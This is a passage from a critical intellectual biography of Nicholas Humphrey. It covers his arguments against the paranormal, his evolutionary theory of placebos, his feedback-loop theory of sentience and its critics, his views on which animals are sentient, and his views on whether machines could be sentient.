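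In *Soul Searching* (1995), Humphrey argued that people believe in the paranormal because they want to be more than matter. If minds can bend spoons or read other minds, perhaps we have souls that can outlive our bodies. Crane found this plausible but said it drew little on interviews or surveys, and he suspected that Humphrey had known his conclusion before he started. The American publisher, worried about offending believers, changed the title to *Leaps of Faith*.

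Humphrey also wanted to show that the beliefs are false without finding the flaw in every experiment. He called his main tool the argument from unwarranted design. If a phenomenon occurs only under odd restrictions that the theory behind it gives no reason for, we should suspect another cause. Gottlieb (1996), in *Matter over mind*, gives the example of Clever Hans, a German horse who tapped out the answers to sums. Hans succeeded only when someone he could see knew the answer. An ability to do arithmetic wouldn't explain that limit, but watching people for a cue to stop tapping would. Uri Geller, who claimed to bend metal with his mind, bent spoons but not pokers, and had to touch the spoons first. Humphrey made the same point about Jesus, whose miracles resembled the tricks of other wonder-workers of the time.

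Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate in physics who was sympathetic to parapsychology, replied in Times Higher Education's *Psychic shock* (1995) that ordinary skills are restricted too. His example was that Humphrey wrote books on psychology but none on physics, which nobody found suspicious. In New Scientist's *Natural born believers?*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore compared telepathy with electricity. She wrote that the sparks from cat's fur and amber were real in 1795, although nobody could say why china and orange peel gave none.

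These replies show that an unexplained restriction is not enough on its own to discredit a paranormal power. It counts against the power to the extent that it would be more probable if the cause were a trick or a cue than if the power were real. With Hans and Geller the difference is large, because their abilities had the limits that a trick or a cue would have. With early electricity, the restriction to amber rather than china would not have helped a cheat, and anyone could repeat the result.

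The argument is much weaker against laboratory studies that report a small statistical excess of correct guesses. In ganzfeld experiments, one person looks at a picture while another, cut off from normal sights and sounds, tries to receive it. Humphrey suggested that sound might have leaked from the sender's room to the experimenter, but Josephson pointed out that the researchers who raised this possibility had tested it statistically and found no support for it. Blackmore complained that Humphrey gave the ganzfeld work two pages and dismissed hundreds of studies of mind over matter with one dated quotation. The results did need more patient treatment. Failures to replicate, such as one reported in 1999, are a better reason for doubt than anything in *Soul Searching*. That year Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman pooled 30 later ganzfeld studies and found almost no effect, though parapsychologists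 disputed their selection.

Humphrey went further and claimed that paranormal explanations are logically impossible. In *The bounds of reason*, published in Prospect, he argued that a cause cannot specify an effect containing more information than the cause does. One coin toss can start a complicated train of events, but it cannot select one outcome from a thousand. He concluded that a friend's thought of a number could not contain enough information to produce the image of that number in Humphrey's brain.

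The principle is sound but misapplied here, because picking out a number between one and ten takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information. The receiver's brain could supply the rest of the image, as it does when somebody says "seven" aloud. Humphrey's better point was that two brains encode the same thought differently, so one could not simply read the other's activity. Josephson answered that strangers without a common language can communicate by gesture. That shows a common code is possible, but gestures are carried by light, and nobody has found a comparable carrier for telepathy. Crane agreed that telepathy doesn't happen, but thought it mistaken and unnecessary for a sceptic to claim that it couldn't.

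### Why the body waits for a sugar pill

Humphrey next taught at the New School for Social Research in New York and held a fellowship at the London School of Economics that is usually dated from 1998. The posts overlapped, since *Great Expectations*, a keynote lecture he gave in Stockholm in July 2000, lists both addresses. He was still at the London School of Economics in 2005.

The lecture was about placebos, treatments that work only because the patient believes in them. The 2002 version of *Great Expectations* opens with a story about Humphrey's small daughter, Ada, who had trodden on nettles. Humphrey rubbed the rash with a dock leaf, the traditional English remedy, but told her it was a dandelion, and the rash went on hurting. He then rubbed it with a dandelion leaf that she took for a dock, and within minutes the rash was gone. He knew this proved nothing, and the sting would have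 been fading anyway by the time he used the second leaf.

Such cases led him to ask why people who can heal themselves should wait for a sugar pill. He reasoned that the body must be limiting its own healing, and that natural selection would have allowed this only if getting well too soon could do harm.

Humphrey gave two reasons why the body might hold back from healing itself fully. First, many symptoms are defences. Pain makes an injured animal rest, and fever helps to fight infection, so switching them off is easy but may be unwise while the danger lasts. Second, fighting an infection or repairing a wound takes a lot of energy, and an animal that uses all its reserves on one infection may have none left for the next. While a child's immune system is developing, it uses as much energy as the brain. Animals lose weight if researchers stimulate their immune systems without giving them extra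 food.

Humphrey therefore proposed that the brain runs a kind of health budget, based on what is likely to happen next. A hunter who sprains an ankle chasing a gazelle should stop, but he should keep running if a lion is chasing him. Someone with a cold who is safe at home can mount a full immune response, while a traveller facing unknown dangers should keep something back. News that help has arrived makes the future look safer and raises hope, which signals to the healing system that it can drop its defences and use its reserves. A placebo has the same effect by giving false news. Humphrey accepted that the response could then be a mistake, and he saw it as a by-product of a system that evolved to use true information.

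Humphrey cited as support experiments by Shlomo Breznitz, a colleague at the New School, who asked people to keep a hand in ice-cold water. Of those who knew the test would last four minutes, 60% held out to the end, compared with 30% of those who were told nothing. Humphrey suspected that the first group felt less pain, but Breznitz did not report measuring that. Those people may have felt just as much pain and decided that they could stand it for four minutes.

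A more serious difficulty is that placebos may do far less than he supposed. He quoted a doctor's estimate that they work in at least a third of patients, but many people who improve after a placebo would have improved without it. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche tested for this in three reviews, the last covering more than 200 trials, by comparing patients given placebos with patients given no treatment. Slate Star Codex's *Powerless Placebos* (2018) summarises the reviews as finding little benefit overall, with possible small effects in a few conditions, mostly pain.

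This weakens one half of the theory much more than the other. The evidence fits the idea that reassurance lets people drop a defence. Pain is a defence that the brain can turn down using few resources, and *Placebo Effects in Modern Medicine* (2026) describes how placebos engage the brain's own opioid pathways. But the paper lists effects on immune function only as potential, so there is little support for the more striking claim that a sugar pill releases stored powers of healing, for which Humphrey cited a woman whose cancer disappeared after she took up dieting and positive thinking.

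Pete Trimmer, with Marshall, Fromhage and colleagues, built a computer model on Humphrey's argument and showed that its reasoning about the body's resources is coherent. Barras (2012), in *Evolution could explain the placebo effect*, reports that the model suggests the immune system has an on-off switch controlled by the mind. In the model, animals did best by tolerating a mild infection in harsh conditions and fighting it in good ones. But the modellers had assumed that fighting infection drains the body's resources, and a model cannot establish that a doctor's reassurance operates such a switch in people.

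*An enactive account of placebo effects* describes Leander Steinkopf's adaptation of the idea, which proposes that pain, swelling and fever partly serve to attract help and so can subside once help has come. This version fits the evidence on pain better because it doesn't assume that the body holds hidden reserves. Humphrey kept his view that the body budgets its resources for healing. In *The evolutionary psychology of healing* (2012), he and John Skoyles argued that humans may be the best of all animals at managing their own recovery because they are so good at forecasting the resources it will require.

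Humphrey collected the placebo paper and other essays of these years in *The Mind Made Flesh* (2002). The central essay, "How to Solve the Mind-Body Problem", had already been the subject of a symposium in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. In it he again treated sensation as a form of activity. *Using Uri to get into J. C.'s head*, in Times Higher Education, welcomed this approach because neuroscientists understand how a brain controls action far better than how it could produce private images. It was still unclear what an animal gained from such sensations. By 2005, in his answer to Edge's question *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, Humphrey was calling human consciousness "a conjuring trick" by natural selection that makes people value their own and others' lives more highly.

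## The theory of sentience, its critics and the question of machines, 2006 to 2026

*Seeing Red* (2006) grew out of lectures at Harvard in which Humphrey asked his audience to look at a screen filled with red light. Someone who does this perceives that the screen is red. On Humphrey's theory, they also do something he called "redding", and this activity is the sensation of red. Redding is internal, but it evolved from the wriggle with which a remote ancestor reacted to red light. A sensation seems to last slightly longer than an instant. Humphrey thought that feedback in the brain creates this "extended present", which he compared to the fleeting moments in Monet's paintings. He also now proposed that the purpose of sensation is to give each of us a Self whose life seems worth pursuing.

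Susan Blackmore, in her Times Higher Education review *Sensational visions of self*, enjoyed the short book and found it so full of ideas that she had to stop and think on every page. The philosopher John Searle wrote in The New York Review of Books in November 2006 that Humphrey had gone wrong from the start.

### Searle and the equation

Humphrey wanted to solve the mind-body problem with the equation mind = brain. Searle replied that the two sides of an equation must be the same kind of thing. A hundred cents can equal a dollar but not a month. An experience of red exists only for the person who has it, whereas the firing of neurons would look the same to any observer.

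Humphrey had tried to narrow this gap from both ends, by again treating sensations as bodily actions, comparable to waving, and by describing the brain in terms of commands, loops and feedback. Searle answered that no number of loops on the brain's side of the equation amounts to an experience, and that if the loops cause the experience, the causes explain it and the equation adds nothing. Josh Weisberg liked the book much better, but in his review for Nature he too found that Humphrey had not explained how feedback produces awareness. Natika Newton, another sympathetic reviewer, thought Humphrey had not shown how differences between bodily responses could match differences as great as that between red and pain.

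Searle also argued against the claim that all consciousness is sensation, using much the same example of abstract thought that Kirkus Reviews had raised against *A History of the Mind*. He wrote that blindsight shows that some perception is unconscious but gives no reason to think that all perception is.

Humphrey has since changed his views on these points considerably. In episode 311 of *The Jim Rutt Show*, he describes thoughts, memories and intentions as conscious but not part of sentience. He has also stopped looking for brain states that have the properties of experience. In his 2025 paper, he compares a sensation to *Moby Dick*. Nothing in the printed text is white or like a whale, but a reader interprets it as a story about a white whale. Similarly, he argues, nothing in the brain needs to be red for the brain to represent redness.

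This answers Searle's point about equations, because a description can be unlike the thing it describes. But Humphrey still has to answer Weisberg's question of why reading this particular signal feels like something. People can follow *Moby Dick* without picturing a whale, and a brain could presumably register "this is redness" without feeling anything.

### Illusion or surrealism?

In *Soul Dust* (2011) Humphrey suggested that sensations only seem to have their mysterious properties. The psychologist Richard Gregory had built a wooden object that looks like an impossible solid triangle from one particular viewpoint. Humphrey proposed that a pattern of brain activity might likewise create the impression of something impossible. He called the pattern an "ipsundrum", a conundrum that one makes for oneself. *Soul Dust* describes the result as a "magical-mystery show" that we stage in our own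 heads and that makes us feel special.

The philosopher Keith Frankish wrote that the book had changed his mind about consciousness, and he later became a leading advocate of illusionism. Galen Strawson called its central contentions "hopeless" in the Observer. His general objection to such views is that seeming to feel pain already is feeling pain, and Searle had made much the same point in 2006. Mary Midgley was sceptical in the Guardian. A reviewer for Metapsychology thought Humphrey was wrong to start by taking the world of science for granted and then try to fit experience into it.

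Humphrey eventually dropped the word "illusion". He said on The Jim Rutt Show that Dennett, who had already been calling consciousness an illusion, took up the comparison with the impossible triangle enthusiastically. Humphrey himself lost faith in it. Calling an experience an illusion implies that the person having it has made a mistake, and leads people to think that illusionists deny consciousness altogether. In a 2016 paper, "Redder than Red", he proposed "surrealism" instead. Picasso had said that his sculpture of a goat was more like a goat than a real goat, and Humphrey thinks our sensation of red exaggerates in a similar way.

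In 2025 he denied that the representation of sensation is an illusion, because it does not misinform the subject about what is happening. A pain in the toe correctly indicates that something is wrong with the toe. Dennett could have agreed, since illusionists accept that pains carry useful information but deny that they have the special inner quality they seem to have. Humphrey also denies that anything in the brain has this quality. He even thinks that consciousness leads us to believe falsely that we exist outside nature, and that this belief is good for us. The disagreement over illusionism is therefore largely about what to call the view, and Humphrey titled a 2026 lecture "the reality of an illusion".

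Humphrey and Dennett differed more substantially over whether consciousness comes in degrees. Dennett thought it did, and that some creatures have only scraps of it. Humphrey thinks it is either on or off. He points to waking up, when colours and sounds seem to return all at once. This is weak evidence, since someone who was half conscious a moment ago may not remember it. His better argument is an analogy with audio feedback. When a microphone gets too close to a loudspeaker, the sound suddenly becomes a howl, and Humphrey thinks the feedback loops behind sensation start just as abruptly.

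### From a wriggle to a self

In *Sentience* (Oxford 2022, MIT Press 2023), Humphrey presents the theory through his own career and considers which animals it applies to. Along with Helen and D.B., he describes H.D., a woman who lost her sight at three and had corneal surgery at 27. Afterwards she could point to objects, but she said seeing them had no sensory quality.

Humphrey gave the latest version of the theory in the 2025 paper. He starts with an animal that feels nothing and tries to invent a series of small, useful changes that would lead to an animal that feels as we do.

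The sequence begins, as in *A History of the Mind*, with a simple sea creature that wriggles in response to stimuli. Humphrey now calls these responses sentition, a blend of "sensation" and "volition". The animal wriggles differently in response to red light than to salt, but all its wriggles are reflexes, and it keeps no record of them.

Later, the animal would benefit from knowing what is happening to it, so that it can plan. It can find out by monitoring its own response. When its brain commands a wriggle, it also keeps a copy of the command, which physiologists call an efference copy. Each stimulus produces its own wriggle, so the animal can infer from the copy what touched it and whether that was good or bad.

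Eventually, recoiling every time red light appears no longer helps, though the information is still useful. As in the 1992 theory, the response then moves inside the brain, a step Humphrey now calls privatization. Its commands go to a map of the body where signals from the sense organs arrive, creating a loop.

Activity can go round such a loop for some time after the stimulus. Humphrey suggests describing it with a delay differential equation, which in its simplest form is dx/dt = F(x(t), x(t − τ)). The variable x is the activity in the loop and τ is the time a signal takes to go round, so the rate at which the activity changes depends on its present level and its level one trip earlier. Even with a single variable, such a system can settle into very complicated patterns, called attractors, and small changes to the loop can alter them drastically. Humphrey thinks that, through such changes,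 natural selection shaped an attractor that the animal reads as a sensation with a phenomenal quality.

The early steps are reasonable. Brains use efference copies, for example to keep the world looking still when the eyes move, and they are full of feedback loops. Humphrey calls the sequence "something of a try-on" and accepts that nobody has yet seen the attractors he describes in a living brain. He offers it as a proof that a materialist explanation is possible. It succeeds as a sketch of how such loops could have evolved, but it does not answer Weisberg's question.

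Humphrey asks what we would lose without these attractors in order to explain why natural selection favoured them. D.B. did not regard his successful guesses as his own, so Humphrey infers that a person with blindsight and its equivalent in every other sense, who would have no sensations, would have no sense of self. In his account, sensations made each animal matter to itself. It could then suppose that others had selves too, and use its own feelings to imagine theirs.

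This inference conflicts with Humphrey's suggestion, in the same paper, that normal vision on one side keeps patients like D.B. from noticing what they perceive on the other. If this suggestion is right, the missing sensations may not be why D.B. disowned his guesses. T.N., as Humphrey describes him, regards some of his perceptions as his own despite having no visual sensations, contrary to what Humphrey's account of the self would lead us to expect.

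### Why only mammals and birds?

Humphrey thinks sentience appeared about 200 million years ago with warm-blooded animals, and that only mammals and birds have it. He gives two reasons. A warm-blooded animal can be active at night, in winter and on mountains, and he thinks this physical independence encouraged a stronger sense of self. Warmth also speeds up the brain. Nerves conduct about 5% faster for each degree Celsius, so warming an animal from 15 °C to 37 °C multiplies the speed by 1.05²², or about 2.9. At a bird's 40 °C the factor is about 3.4. Signals then take less time to go round a loop, and Humphrey suggests that this allowed activity in the loop to sustain itself.

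The figures are plausible, but they don't separate mammals and birds from other animals. Many desert lizards keep themselves between 35 and 40 °C by basking, so their nerves should get a similar benefit while they are active. A signal's travel time also depends on distance. If a loop in a large mammal's brain is ten times as long as one in a small, cold brain, a signal moving 2.9 times as fast still takes more than three times as long to complete it, other things being equal.

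Another difficulty is mathematical. In 1977 Michael Mackey and Leon Glass published a delay equation that models how the body regulates its blood cells. With the usual constants, the system settles at a steady level when the delay is short, cycles when it is longer, and becomes chaotic when it is longer still. In that system at least, shortening the delay leads away from the complicated attractors that Humphrey's theory needs. He may still be right that a signal is more likely to keep a loop going if it returns quickly, but he gives no model of the loop that would show which effect matters more.

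The evolution of mammals and birds also poses a problem for the theory. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and biologists generally think that warm-bloodedness evolved separately in the two lines. When Jim Rutt asked about this, Humphrey suggested that sentience might go back to a primitive ancestor of both. But then sentience would probably be older than warm-bloodedness, and lizards, which descend from the same ancestor, might have inherited it. If sentience instead evolved twice, it is hard to see why Humphrey considers it so improbable that it may have happened nowhere else in the universe.

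He also argues from blindsight. A frog sees with the midbrain pathway that Helen relied on, so he infers that, like her, it has no visual sensations. A reader commenting on *Only mammals and birds are sentient, according to neuroscientist Nick Humphrey's theory* pointed out that a frog's midbrain may do things that the cortex took over in mammals. If so, Helen's damaged brain would be poor evidence about what a frog with an intact brain experiences.

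Humphrey thinks sentience must show in behaviour, since natural selection could not otherwise have favoured it. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, make the same point about philosophers' "zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. If feeling has a function of its own, a creature without it could not do everything we do. But they also warn that phenomenal consciousness and access to information may be two aspects of one biological phenomenon. If so, no animals have access without feeling, whereas Humphrey thinks many do.

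In *Sentience* Humphrey proposes five signs of sentience in an animal. It has a robust sense of self, centred on sensory experience. It seeks out sensations for their own sake. It treats itself and others as similar selves, an "I" and a "you". It keeps a sense of its own identity over time, and it uses its own mind to understand what others feel. Humphrey thinks chimpanzees, dogs and parrots show such signs, and that lobsters, lizards and frogs do not.

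He puts octopuses in the second group. They are highly intelligent, but in his view they don't seek sensations, have little sense of themselves as individuals and take no interest in how other octopuses feel. He imagines engineering an octopus to be sentient, and predicts that its genes for sentience would soon disappear because they would not help it survive.

The evidence about play is less clear. Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson reported in 1999 that two of eight octopuses in an aquarium repeatedly squirted water at a floating pill bottle, which then drifted back to them. In an experiment from Lars Chittka's laboratory, bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls without any reward. Humphrey was not convinced that the bees were doing it for the thrill. He may be right, but he interprets the evidence on apes more generously. Gorillas mostly fail to recognise themselves in mirrors,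 and he suggested to Rutt that they might be too sophisticated to accept a reflection as themselves, while other animals might pass the test by cheating. A small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse, has passed one version of it. If he discounts both the gorillas' failures and the fish's success, the test can hardly support the line he draws between them.

In 2021 Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics came to a very different conclusion about octopuses, after reviewing more than 300 studies of cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid) and decapods (such as crabs and lobsters) for the British government. They used eight criteria for sentience, including whether pain receptors connect to parts of the brain that integrate information, whether painkillers change the response to injury, and whether an injured animal values relief. They were confident that octopuses met seven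 of the eight. In one experiment, Robyn Crook injected octopuses with dilute acid. The octopuses then avoided the chamber where they had been injected, and preferred one where they had received a local anaesthetic. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers both cephalopods and decapods.

Humphrey could say that octopuses do all this with cognitive consciousness alone. But he would then need a reason not to say the same about an injured dog, and his reason is that dogs show signs of a self. He tests for sentience by looking for the benefits he thinks it brings. If he is wrong about those benefits, a solitary animal that never plays or thinks about others could suffer and still fail his tests.

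Several reviewers of *Sentience* objected to Humphrey's claim that sentience evolved late, partly because of what it implies for animal welfare. Others liked the book, including the psychiatrists Riadh Abed and Paul St John-Smith, who welcomed it as an antidote to panpsychism, the view that everything has some degree of experience. Humphrey has since suggested that newborn babies may not feel phenomenal pain, because the visual cortex is still immature at birth and the same might be true of other senses. Doctors operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic into the 1980s, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain. A conjecture about feedback loops is not a good enough reason to withhold protection when a mistake could cause that much suffering.

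### Could a machine be sentient?

Humphrey thinks cognitive consciousness is fairly easy to engineer, and that artificial intelligence already has versions of it. He told The Jim Rutt Show that machines are not yet sentient. On his theory, making them more intelligent would not make them sentient. A sentient machine would need loops through which it responds to what is happening to it, a suitable attractor in those loops, and a self that reads the attractor as a sensation. He thinks AI might learn to understand other minds in some other way.

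In his Aeon essay *Seeing and somethingness*, Humphrey allows that engineers might one day build a sentient machine. He also thinks that a being's moral claim on us comes from its sentience. A machine with only cognitive consciousness would be interesting to deal with but would not need rights, whereas anyone who built a sentient machine would presumably owe it some care. Dennett had argued that people should build intelligent tools and did not need conscious artificial colleagues. UQAM's *Daniel C. Dennett Memorial Talk* (2024) announced that Humphrey would take up Dennett's claim that "Will AI achieve consciousness?" is the wrong question.

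Conscium's *Can We Make AIs Sentient* announced a debate for 3 November 2026 between Humphrey and Mark Solms, a neuroscientist at the University of Cape Town, on whether we can make AIs sentient and whether we should. Both men put feeling before thinking, but Solms believes that feeling arises in the brainstem, while Humphrey thinks phenomenal experience depends on the cortex and exists only in social animals that need a developed sense of self. Solms is trying to build artificial agents that feel by giving them needs they must keep in balance to survive, much as an animal must regulate its temperature and energy. He takes the moral consequences of success very seriously. His design doesn't require a social life or Humphrey's attractors, so on Humphrey's theory such an agent could regulate itself perfectly without feeling anything.

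Brain damage provides some evidence for each of them. Blindsight suggests that visual sensation depends on the cortex, as Humphrey says. But people with blindsight are awake and have other feelings, whereas small injuries to the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma. In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker described some children born with almost no cortex who smile, cry and show pleasure in familiar people. Humphrey would have to argue that these children feel nothing or that the cortex they have left is enough. Solms has to show that the brainstem produces feeling and does not merely keep the rest of the brain awake.

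### Prizes

Humphrey received the Pufendorf Medal from Lund University in 2011 and the Mind and Brain Prize in 2015. In January 2026 Darwin College (2026) announced that he had won that year's Dennett Prize, which the International Center for Consciousness Studies awards for advances in philosophy of mind, cognitive science, evolutionary biology or artificial intelligence. He was the committee's unanimous choice and the second person to win the prize, which is $10,000 and a replica of a sculpture by Dennett. He was due to receive it in Rome later that year and give the Daniel Dennett Lecture there.
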